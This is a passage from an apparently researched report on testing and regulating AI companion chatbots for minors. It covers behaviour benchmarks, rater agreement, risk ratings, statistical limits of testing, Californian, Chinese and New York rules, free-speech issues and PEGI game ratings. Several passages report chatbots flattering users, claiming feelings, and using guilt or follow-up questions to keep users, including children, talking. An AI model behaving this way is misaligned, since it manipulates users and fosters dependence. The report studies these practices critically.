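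The researchers wrote 120 opening messages, including a question about what the chatbot most liked doing as a child. A model adapted each one to eight scenarios, from planning a trip to making friends with the chatbot, which gave 960 openings. For each opening, a model playing the user talked with the tested model for five turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. Three judge models from different companies then checked each of the 4,800 replies for 13 of the behaviours, three times per behaviour. A behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three judges found it. The remaining behaviour, use of words such as "I" and "my", needed only a word count.

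The four models, all from 2024, showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Relationship-building behaviours were the most common, and each model validated the user's feelings or opinions in more than half of its messages. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained more human-like behaviour than those about careers or planning. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn, so a single-turn test would miss many of them. Five-turn conversations are also very short compared with talking to the same character every evening for a month.

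Ibrahim and colleagues repeated part of the test using other models to simulate the user, and with a needier and a more hostile user. The four groups of behaviour kept the same order of frequency, but the frequencies changed. This is a problem for any rule with a cut-off, since a product could pass with one simulated user and fail with another.

To see whether the behaviours affect how people perceive a chatbot, the team had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One was instructed to claim feelings, a body and a past, and the other to deny them. People rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, so the judges are counting something that users notice. But two rival products would rarely differ as much as these two versions, and the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice a smaller difference in scores.

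*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested how models respond to people who seek companionship from them. The researchers, at the AI company Hugging Face, studied 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship and listed user behaviours, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 test messages for 31 of these behaviours, and each tested model answered each message once.

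Another model, Qwen-3, scored the replies as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four reinforce companionship: flattery or excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for example by referring the user to friends or professionals. All four tested models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least.

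A single score would have hidden an important difference between Claude-4 and o3-mini. Claude-4 was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as a person when users expressed intimacy. But when users described loneliness, grief or similar troubles, Claude-4 and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries, and o3-mini set more. A rater who cares mainly about distressed teenagers would want the results for messages about such troubles reported separately.

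The traits are also not harmful in themselves. Good listeners ask follow-up questions, for example, though Kaffee and colleagues treat these questions as a possible way of keeping the user talking.

### Where raters disagree

To check the judge models, Ibrahim and colleagues had 37 people rate 924 exchanges, with three people rating each one. The table shows how often the raters agreed on some of the behaviours. It also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

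| Behaviour | Agreement between people | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user | 96% | 0.10 |
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 |
| Having a body | 85% | 0.42 |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.31 |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 |

Raters agreed about empathy only slightly more often than if they had tossed coins. The highest agreement, 96%, was on explicit mentions of a relationship, but it is weak evidence of reliability because such mentions were rare. Two raters who answered "no" nearly every time would agree on almost every exchange, even if they never spotted the same mention. All 13 alphas were below 0.67, the paper's cutoff for poor agreement.

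The judge models generally agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That makes them useful for rating personal history, but about as unreliable as people for rating empathy, where adding more judges may not help. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the INTIMA traits with three judges instead of one, and all three chose different labels in only about 1.57% of cases, compared with 22% if they had picked among three labels at random. But the 1.57% leaves out cases where one judge disagreed with the other two, and three models can all make the same mistake.

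A rater can check whether a product has memory, voice and notifications, but has to judge whether it flatters users or implies friendship. "That was a brave decision" is encouragement if the decision was brave and flattery if it was reckless, so the rater has to know what the user decided. "I'm your friend" clearly claims friendship, but "I'm always here for you" could come from a friend or a helpline.

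This is a problem for a rating system, because in the trials on adults a warm style clearly increased attachment, while memory and voice did not clearly do so. A regulator who wants reliable tests may end up with strict rules on memory and voice and vague ones on warmth. A partial solution is to base the rule on specific claims, such as having a childhood or a body, because raters agree fairly well on these. But an operator could comply and still offer a very affectionate character.

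### How Common Sense Media reaches a rating

Common Sense Media combines several of these methods and adds a step that turns the results into a risk level. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the process. Staff first ask the company for information and list every feature to test. Where possible, they open accounts as children or teenagers, with the product's protections switched on. They then pose as a range of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and often repeat a prompt to see how much the replies vary.

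The Institute rates the product on each of its eight principles, using five levels from minimal to unacceptable. It pays special attention to five "Red Lines", categories of severe harm such as helping with self-harm or with the sexual exploitation of minors. Raters assess each harm they document by combining its likelihood with its consequences. A severe harm counts as high risk even if it is unlikely, and as unacceptable at any greater likelihood. A harm with "considerable" consequences, two steps below severe, is never rated above high risk. One severe harm that happens often enough can decide the overall rating, because that rating is not an average.

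In April 2025, Common Sense Media rated Character.AI's overall risk as unacceptable. It found unacceptable risk on three principles (safety, effectiveness and human connection), high risk on four and moderate risk on one.

The system does not score human-likeness separately. The closest principle, support for human connection, includes questions about whether the product builds a "relationship" with the user and whether it makes clear that its social behaviour is simulated. A parent who sees only the overall rating can't tell how much of it is due to companion features and how much to other risks, such as dangerous advice.

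The table also gives no numbers for words such as "occasional" and "probable", and the Youth AI Safety Institute says it bases its ratings on expert judgement rather than mechanically applying a formula, so two careful teams could read the same transcripts and reach different levels. The Institute takes money from some of the companies whose technology it evaluates, though it says it has full control over its results, and its harsh ratings of major products are evidence against funders buying leniency.

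OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the Institute rated it unacceptable, with failing scores on three of the five Red Lines. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the Institute found the chatbot still talked to teenagers like a friend. OpenAI disputed the rating, saying the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Publishing every prompt and reply would help outsiders settle such disputes, but would also let operators prepare for the test. Publishing a sample and keeping the rest secret would be a sensible compromise.

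### What 300 clean conversations can establish

Suppose a rule forbids a chatbot from telling a child that it loves them, and a tester finds no breach in 300 conversations. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of finding no breach is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is 0.00994. At any higher rate, the chance is below 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 1%. When no test finds a breach, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this bound.

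If the product has a million conversations a day, a breach rate of 1% means 10,000 breaches a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. Lowering the bound to 100 breaches a day would take about 30,000 clean conversations, and lowering it to 10 would take about 300,000. Only automated testing can cover that many, and the judge model that scores the conversations can make mistakes. If it misses half of all breaches, the bound from 300 clean conversations doubles to about 2%.

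The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running 30 prompts ten times each provides less information than running 300 different prompts once. A test in which every user is in distress gives a bound for distressed users, which may be the one a regulator wants, but it is of little use for estimating the total across all users. If a character declares its love only after weeks of conversation, 300 short chats could contain no such declaration even though most long-term users receive one.

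The same arithmetic applies to the Youth AI Safety Institute's standard for crises, which requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures. A tester would need 59 detections in a row to be 95% confident that a product meets the standard. A product that only just meets it still misses one disclosure in 20. The Institute accepts that no product will be perfect, and it takes scale into account because a failure rate that is tolerable in a niche product can harm many children in one with millions of users.

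### When a result expires

A test result applies to the version tested. When an operator retrains or replaces the model, any reply can become more or less likely, including replies the update was not meant to affect. The 300 clean conversations then come from a version that is no longer available. The same can happen when the operator keeps the model but rewrites its hidden instructions or adjusts a safety filter.

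A July rating of the teenage version of ChatGPT would have been wrong by September, too strict in some respects and too lenient in others. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections got worse, although OpenAI had promised stronger ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the new version largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep users talking but kept other invitations to stay.

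Ratings can also become outdated when a product changes. In July 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Character.AI* page still showed results from the April 2025 tests, eight months after the company ended open-ended chat for minors. The advice to keep under-18s away may still have been right, but parents could not learn from the page what a teenager would now find in the app.

AI models can gain new capabilities every week or month, as KVIA noted in a report on the Institute's launch, and an outside rater may not know that a product has changed unless the operator has to announce it. Raters of online games face a milder form of this problem. A rating should therefore carry a date and a model version, and lapse when the operator makes a major change.

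Testing by hand is too slow to keep up with the number of products. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, while the Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Risk Assessments* lists 22 assessments of AI products of all kinds. The Institute is now automating its human tests with help from the evaluation groups Transluce and Humane Intelligence, according to its *AI products need a key benchmark*. Ibrahim and colleagues found that each judge model nearly always gave the same answer in all three runs, so one run would probably be enough.

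After an update, one person could recheck memory, voice and notifications in a day or two. To recheck warmth or flattery, the rater would need a whole new set of conversations and people to check a sample of the scores.

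## How laws and bills sort companion features by age

Since 2025, lawmakers and regulators in California, China and New York have drafted four rules that set age limits on companion features. The first, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have had a board sort products into risk tiers. China's rule restricts certain relationships, New York's restricts a list of features, and California's second relies on default settings, banned behaviours and audits. By December 2026 only China's rule was in force. The main duties in the New York law and the second California law start in 2027.

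### A board with four risk tiers

California's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have created something close to a rating system. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes the version of 10 April 2025. That version would have set up a nine-member board, with the governor, the Senate and the Assembly each appointing three members. The board would have had until January 2028 to write criteria for sorting AI products that children were likely to use, weighing the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm against the expected benefit.

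| Tier | Harm against benefit | What the developer had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Harm likely outweighs benefit | Take reasonable steps to keep under-18s out |
| High risk | Benefit may outweigh harm | Assess the product before and after launch |
| Moderate risk | Benefit reasonably outweighs harm | Register and label the product |
| Low risk | Few foreseeable harms, if any | Register and label the product |

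Developers would have used the board's guidance to propose a tier for their products, and later undergone an independent audit. The board could have let them correct good-faith mistakes. The system was modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which also has four risk categories.

The bill limited the board's discretion over companion chatbots by prohibiting any that could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, manipulate the child into harmful behaviour, or cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". Most of the argument would have been about the word "harmful". In the British trial of warm and cold models, warmth increased attachment but had no detectable effect on mental health over a month. A developer would have cited the mental health result and a cautious board the attachment result, and the committee's summary mentions no standard of proof for choosing between them.

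Another clause prohibited products used to assess a child's emotional state, except in medical care and emergencies. Looking for signs of distress in a child's messages is a useful safeguard, but a chatbot that does so would arguably have fallen under this clause. It would then have needed an exception that moved products from prohibited to high risk if the assessment was strictly necessary for the child's health or safety.

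By the time the legislature passed the bill in September 2025, it had removed the board, the tiers and the labels. The final version banned companion chatbots for under-18s if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit talk, or putting validation of the child ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, warning that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

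The warning was reasonable, because even 300,000 test conversations without a bad reply can't show that a language model is incapable of giving one. A cautious company would therefore have blocked minors. The original draft had a similar problem with what a chatbot "can foreseeably do", but at least it included a board that could have set a workable threshold.

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243. According to the same committee's later analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2026), the law requires operators to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them periodically to take a break, and prevent sexually explicit material. It also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

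### China's lines at 14 and 18

China's Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, question answering, work assistants or learning tools if these don't provide such interaction, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

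Nobody under 18 may have a virtual intimate relationship, such as one with a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. All minors must use a special mode with time limits and periodic reminders that the character isn't real. Parents can receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, limit spending and block particular characters.

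A child can therefore sign up without a guardian's consent at 14, and can leave the special mode and have a virtual partner at 18. The age limit of 14 probably comes from China's Personal Information Protection Law, which already required a parent's consent to process the data of children under 14, so providers needed a way to ask for it.

Some of the rules apply to users of all ages, including adults. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency, or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. They must let users leave promptly and may not prolong the conversation to stop them. This last requirement forbids the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that researchers found in several companion apps.

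The ban on intimate relationships depends on how a provider describes a character, so a provider could change the label and keep the conversation much the same. A "boyfriend" is clearly forbidden, but a "study partner" who sends affectionate messages every night may not be. The rule against inducing dependency could still apply to the study partner.

China also requires a provider to assess its service's safety and submit a report to the provincial internet regulator before launching the service or adding human-like features to an existing one. The provider must do this again when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must confirm that the assessment exists before listing the app. This partly resembles the drug model, although the provider does the testing and the regulator mainly reviews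 its report.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. A suspension order or removal from app stores would usually cost a large company far more. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad, because the text doesn't mention them.

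### New York's twelve features

New York's S9051B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines what a chatbot may not do with a minor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. Its scope is much wider than China's because it covers any generative AI system that converses in writing or sound and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts internal business tools, as well as chatbots that provide only customer service, efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance and cannot respond on any other topic. A general assistant such as ChatGPT almost certainly does not qualify for an exemption, though no court has ruled on the question.

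Eight of the twelve "unsafe AI companion features" concern companionship or deception. The examples here are invented.

| What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, including as a fictional character | "I worried about you all day" |
| Imply a personal, professional or authority relationship | "I'm your friend" |
| Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals | "I'd be so sad if you left" |
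| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "You're smarter than your teacher" |
| Raise the user's emotions unprompted | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
| Use health or personal details from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | Asking about Tuesday's test |
| Deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | "I'm more than a program" |
| Use other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general lists them | For regulations to decide |

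The other four cover promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; and sexually explicit material.

The rule sets a single age threshold of 18. An operator may offer these features only to users it has confirmed are adults through an approved method. Users can declare that they are minors, but declaring that they are adults isn't enough. Anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked therefore gets the version for minors. Parents can't unlock any of the features, even for a 17-year-old.

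The memory clause has no exception for safety. If a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information on Tuesday, because it concerns the user's mental health and comes from an earlier session. The attorney general could perhaps fix this by regulation, and probably wouldn't prosecute a company for using such a disclosure, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

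The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. According to a headline linked from Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, but the text Hochul signed contains no private right to sue.

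New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text, Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave the date as 1 June 2027 but could not reconcile it with the bill. The legislature could still delay the start by passing a chapter amendment, a change to a bill that the governor negotiates with lawmakers, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains.

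### California's second attempt

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, keeps the idea of assessing risk but has no board and no product tiers. It applies to companion chatbots, which SB 243 had defined by their ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship. That definition probably includes the main general assistants, since they have human-like features and many people use them for company.

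Earlier drafts of the bill required a risk assessment every year, allowed punitive damages and required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. The final law dropped all three provisions. It instead requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. CalMatters (2026) has the chaptered text (the version that became law) and summaries of earlier drafts on its website.

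The law treats companion features in two ways. Operators must turn some of them off by default for everyone under 18, and only a parent can turn them back on:

- Memory of earlier conversations starts off. From 16 the rule is looser, and an operator can apparently leave memory on if it has controls that stop remembered conversations from weakening its safeguards.
- Push notifications start off.
- A single session can last one hour, and a day's total is two hours.

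A teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's can't change these settings. The law also requires that parents be able to block the chatbot completely, but only for children under 16.

Whatever a parent wants, operators must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must do the same to stop it from discouraging breaks, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, or giving praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

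SB 1119's memory rule avoids New York's problem because information needed for a child's safety doesn't count as persistent memory. The chatbot can therefore connect a vague remark on Tuesday with a mention of self-harm on Monday. The law also requires a crisis protocol. An operator that detects a believable, immediate risk of suicide or self-harm must alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

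Independent auditors will check whether operators comply. Existing chatbots must have their first audit by 1 January 2029, then another every two years and before any major change that raises the risk to children. The public will see only a high-level summary, but the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, which handled simulated adolescent crises much worse than general assistants did.

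An operator can also avoid most of the law by refusing minors. It must still assess users' ages and explain publicly how it does so, but the requirements for a risk assessment, default settings and an audit apply only to operators that allow child users. A small company might find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to build a safer version for them.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, and their parents, can also sue over violations of the main safeguards.

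### One character under four rules

The bookshop character described earlier has a memory and a voice, and it often says that it worries about the user. In this example, it also calls itself the user's friend and never engages in romance or sex. Three people, aged 12, 15 and 19, want to use it.

| Rule | Age 12 | Age 15 | Age 19 | Age lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB 1064, first draft | No access if it could cause a harmful attachment | Same as at 12 | Full version | 18 |
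| China's Measures | Guardian's consent and minor mode | Minor mode | Full version, with warnings if the user seems dependent | 14 and 18 |
| New York's S9051B | Voice allowed; no friendship, feelings or memory of personal matters | Same as at 12 | Full version after an age check | 18 |
| California's SB 1119 | Voice allowed; no claims of feelings; a parent controls memory and time, and can block access | Same as at 12 | Full version once the operator knows the user is an adult | 16 and 18 |

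In China the character could probably still call itself a friend, because friendship isn't among the examples of intimate relationships that Latham & Watkins list. In New York it couldn't tell either of the younger users that it was their friend. It also couldn't play a human who works in a bookshop, because a fictional human character counts as an unsafe feature even if the user knows it is fictional. The 12-year-old could still talk to a synthetic voice for hours, as long as the voice behaved like a machine.

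In California, the character could keep its name, humour and voice, but it would have to stop claiming to worry, and the call would end after an hour. A parent could turn its memory back on for the 12-year-old, which no parent in New York can do. The rules change slightly when the 15-year-old turns 16, because the operator no longer has to give the parent a way to block access.

China and California have age tiers, though California's line at 16 affects only memory and the parent's power to block access. AB 1064 had four risk tiers but a single age line, so it would have treated a first-grader and a high-school senior alike. New York has one list and one age line. A 12-year-old and a 15-year-old would not get very different products under any of the four rules. Even in China, the main difference is whether a guardian has agreed.

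A single age cutoff is easier to enforce, and the experiments on companion features provide no evidence for a cutoff at 14 or 16. But a rule that treats everyone under 18 as equally vulnerable will be either too strict for 17-year-olds or too lenient for 10-year-olds. Letting parents adjust some settings, as California does, is a fairly simple way to reduce that problem, at least for children with attentive parents.

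None of the rules sets an age limit for voice, which fits the trial evidence. Their treatment of memory fits that evidence less well. Both American laws restrict memory in precise terms (New York's specifies twelve hours), but they cover warmth, which affected attachment far more, with looser terms such as "flattery" and "emotional appeals". Privacy is a separate reason to limit memory.

### Other states and countries

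By July 2026, twelve American states, including California and New York, had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse, most recently Hawaii. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that states were moving from basic disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating how chatbots work. New York's earlier companion law, which S9051B leaves in place, takes the older approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that it applies to users of all ages and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Gluck said that the New York and California approaches could become models for other states when legislatures return in 2027.

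In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to prevent users under 18 from accessing sexually explicit material and content that encourages self-harm. A friendly character that avoids such material can remain open to children. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, because it applies to platforms where people interact with one another.

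The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share content with one another. A companion that only talks with one user could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would not set a minimum age for companion features such as memory or affection.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, and it requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, which would be hard to show for most companion features. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution wasn't binding, but its three age bands (under 13, 13 to 15, and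 16 and over) are closer to a film rating system than anything in the American laws.

### Where flattery begins

Critics of the New York law say companies can't tell what it forbids. Gluck told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law doesn't define "flattery", for example. A chatbot's reply that the last line of a student's poem is lovely could be flattery, a personal opinion, both or neither.

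People who rated chatbot replies for validation and empathy agreed poorly with one another, which supports the critics. An attorney general's staff would probably agree no better without detailed instructions.

The penalties make this more serious. If each flattering reply to a minor counted as a violation, a popular chatbot that gave 10,000 of them in a day could face $250 million in penalties, at the maximum of $25,000 each. The law forbids providing a feature and doesn't say whether each reply is a separate violation, and an attorney general is unlikely to seek that much. But a company that can't rule it out has a strong reason to make its chatbot very cold or to exclude minors.

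Supporters can reply that laws often use general words and leave regulators and courts to make them precise. Consumer law forbids "deceptive" advertising without listing every deception. New York's attorney general can issue rules, and could specify that praise for a particular strength in a pupil's work isn't flattery. This is a good answer for the long run, but it helps less in January. Two days after the signing, with the law only two months from taking effect, Bot Mutiny had found no such rules.

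California's wording is somewhat safer for companies. An operator has to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery, so a single gushing reply isn't necessarily a breach. The phrase "disproportionate to the context" also at least requires a rater to look at what the user did. But a company can comply on paper with a policy and some testing while its chatbot still flatters users excessively.

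### Bans on useful tools

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected to an earlier version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It said that version would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools that benefit minors every day. Newsom had made much the same objection to AB 1064.

The signed New York law could restrict some educational uses of chatbots. A history class couldn't question a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln, because the chatbot would be portraying a human. A tutor that remembers a pupil's trouble with fractions might be using "matters personal to the user", and a chatbot that calls itself a tutor may be implying a professional relationship. The exemption for research and technical assistance would apply only if the chatbot could discuss nothing else, and it is unclear whether it includes teaching.

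But most homework help doesn't need these features. A chatbot can explain photosynthesis without claiming to be anyone's friend, and it can call one opening paragraph clearer than another without claiming a personal preference. Adolescents in the transcript experiment didn't find the affectionate chatbot significantly more helpful than the plain one, so students may lose little if chatbots leave affection out of schoolwork.

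The bill's sponsor was concerned with something more specific than homework tools. According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, using guilt to prolong the conversation. A much narrower law could have banned only that practice. New York chose broad categories, which are harder to evade but also cover the Lincoln chatbot.

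The loss could be greater for teenagers who use a chatbot to talk about things they can't raise at home. New York doesn't forbid such conversations, and it lets the chatbot respond directly when a user brings up their feelings. But the chatbot isn't allowed to ask follow-up questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response, or to remember the conversation the next day. This would remove a source of dependence for some teenagers, while others would lose most of what made the chatbot worth talking to. No trial has tested a chatbot restricted in this way.

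The restrictions burden adults too. Brinsa points out that every user in New York gets the restricted version until the operator has checked their age. A 19-year-old who wants to use the bookshop character has to go through an age check, and can't use the character if they object to the check on privacy grounds.

### Free speech

The US Constitution protects speech to and by minors. In the most relevant precedent, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to under-18s. The Court held that games are protected speech and that a state can't bar children from a new category of speech just because it considers the speech harmful. Such a law has to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

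California lost partly because its evidence was weak. The Court said the studies showed correlation rather than causation, and the effects were small and no different from those of other media such as cartoons. Evidence on companion features would face similar objections. The randomised trials are better evidence than California had in 2011, but they studied adults and found no average effect on mental health. The evidence about minors consists mainly of surveys, users' accounts and individual tragedies.

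The Court also rejected the argument that the law helped parents. Some parents didn't mind their children buying violent games, it said, so the law enforced what the state thought parents ought to want. New York's law is open to the same criticism, because it overrides a parent who is happy for a 16-year-old to have a chatbot with opinions. California's default settings are easier to defend, since a parent can change them.

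Two of the justices who voted against the games law, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, did so because they thought its definition of a violent game was too vague. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden tend to avoid saying things the law allows. The complaint that "flattery" is too vague is therefore also a constitutional objection.

*Brown* might not apply, however, if a chatbot's replies aren't speech in the constitutional sense. Nobody at Character.AI writes a particular reply the way a game's designers write its story. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the company and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that its chatbot's output was speech. The ruling left the question open, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Even if the chatbot has no right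 to speak, its users may have a right to receive what it produces, much as readers can have a right to receive a book by a foreign author who has no constitutional rights.

A state could also argue that it is regulating a product's design. This argument is fairly convincing for rules on notifications, time limits and memory, which don't depend on what the chatbot says. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds for minors, partly because it wasn't clear that such feeds express any message of the platform's own. The argument is much weaker for a ban on "personal opinions", which restricts replies because of what they express.

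The Supreme Court has become more willing to accept age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, under a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. But the law covered sexual material that states could already keep from minors, and the Court treated the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping it from them. The ruling therefore helps New York defend its clause on sexually explicit conduct. It gives much less support to an age check for friendliness, because a chatbot's statement "I'm your friend" isn't in any category of speech that states may withhold from children.

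A court would therefore probably judge each provision of the two American laws separately. The clauses on self-harm and sexual material have the strongest justification, and default settings that parents can change restrict little. New York's clauses on opinions and flattery seem the most likely to be struck down. Under both laws, if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force, so New York could lose its ban on flattery and still forbid a chatbot from encouraging a 15-year-old to keep secrets from adults who could help.

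## Game ratings that cover functions as well as content

Age ratings for video games began as a response to violence and sex on screen. Some boards now also set ages according to how a game takes money, lets strangers talk to each other or draws players back. PEGI (Pan-European Game Information), the industry's own system, has made the biggest recent change. It rates games 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18 and operates in 38 countries. Since 1 June 2026, it has applied interactive risk criteria to newly submitted games, which cover what a product lets users do or pushes them to do, apart from its content. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that PEGI already had labels for in-game purchases and random items, but they didn't affect the age rating. A football game could therefore sell loot boxes and still be rated 3.

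### What now raises the age

A loot box is a purchase whose contents the player discovers only after paying. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, PEGI's term "paid random items" also covers card packs and prize wheels, even when the prizes are purely decorative. The ages below come from Bird & Bird and, for social casinos, from Ask About Games' *Loot Boxes and Paid Random Items*, a British guide for parents.

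| Feature | Lowest possible age |
| --- | --- |
| Paid random items | 16 |
| Social casinos, such as slot-machine games that take repeated payments | 18 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| Tradable blockchain items that players need in order to play | 18 |
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Loss of content or progress for staying away | 12 |
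| Communication with no way to block or report anyone | 18 |

PEGI found it hard to write a rule for features that bring players back. Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European online-safety workers, explains that someone who plays a game constantly may have a problem or may just love the game. PEGI chose a narrower test that an examiner can check: whether players who stay away lose something they already had. It sees a daily reward as more like an episode that ends on a cliffhanger, and rates it 7 mainly to inform parents. Dirk Bosmans, PEGI's director general, saw no reason to give a very high rating to Animal Crossing, a gentle game about village life, according to PC Gamer's *Europe's game rating agency takes aim at in-app purchases, loot boxes*.

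Two of the rules that lead to an 18 will change little, but the loot-box rule will change the ratings of famous games. Publishers of blockchain games haven't objected, because they don't aim at minors. Bosmans expects to see few games with unrestricted communication, which would be illegal to sell in the UK anyway, and called the rule on them "a line in the sand".

### How a football game gets a 16

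EA Sports FC 27 has a mode called Ultimate Team, and the series sells random packs of player cards for it. Under PEGI's standard procedure, the publisher first answers a set of yes-or-no questions about the game. Answering "yes" to the question about paid random items is now enough for a 16 rating, even if the rest of the game is harmless.

That rating is provisional. Examiners then watch footage of the game to find anything the publisher missed or misunderstood, and play the game themselves. NICAM, a Dutch institute, checks games rated 3 and 7 for PEGI, and Britain's Games Rating Authority checks those rated 12, 16 and 18. The examination takes 4 to 10 working days, according to Ask About Games' *PEGI Ratings Offer Parents Much More Than Age Limits*. The publisher then receives a licence with the symbols it must display, and the examiners publish a short explanation for consumers.

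EA Sports FC 27 was released with a PEGI 16 rating, as PC Gamer's *EA Sports FC 27 gets a PEGI 16 rating in Europe* reported. Earlier games in the series were rated 3. In the UK, ratings of 3 and 7 are advisory, but shops may not sell a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to anyone below that age, so the new criteria mean that shops cannot sell FC 27 to anyone under 16. In North America, the game is rated "Everyone", as Epic Games Store's *EA SPORTS FC™ 27* page shows.

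Most digital games are released without an examiner reviewing them first. Their developers fill in a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which automatically produces ratings for many countries at once. GamesMarket's *USK Annual Statistics* reports that in 2025 the German board examined 1,675 games, while the automated system issued 1.3 million ratings. For games rated automatically, the loot-box rule depends on developers answering truthfully.

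### Re-rating games already on sale

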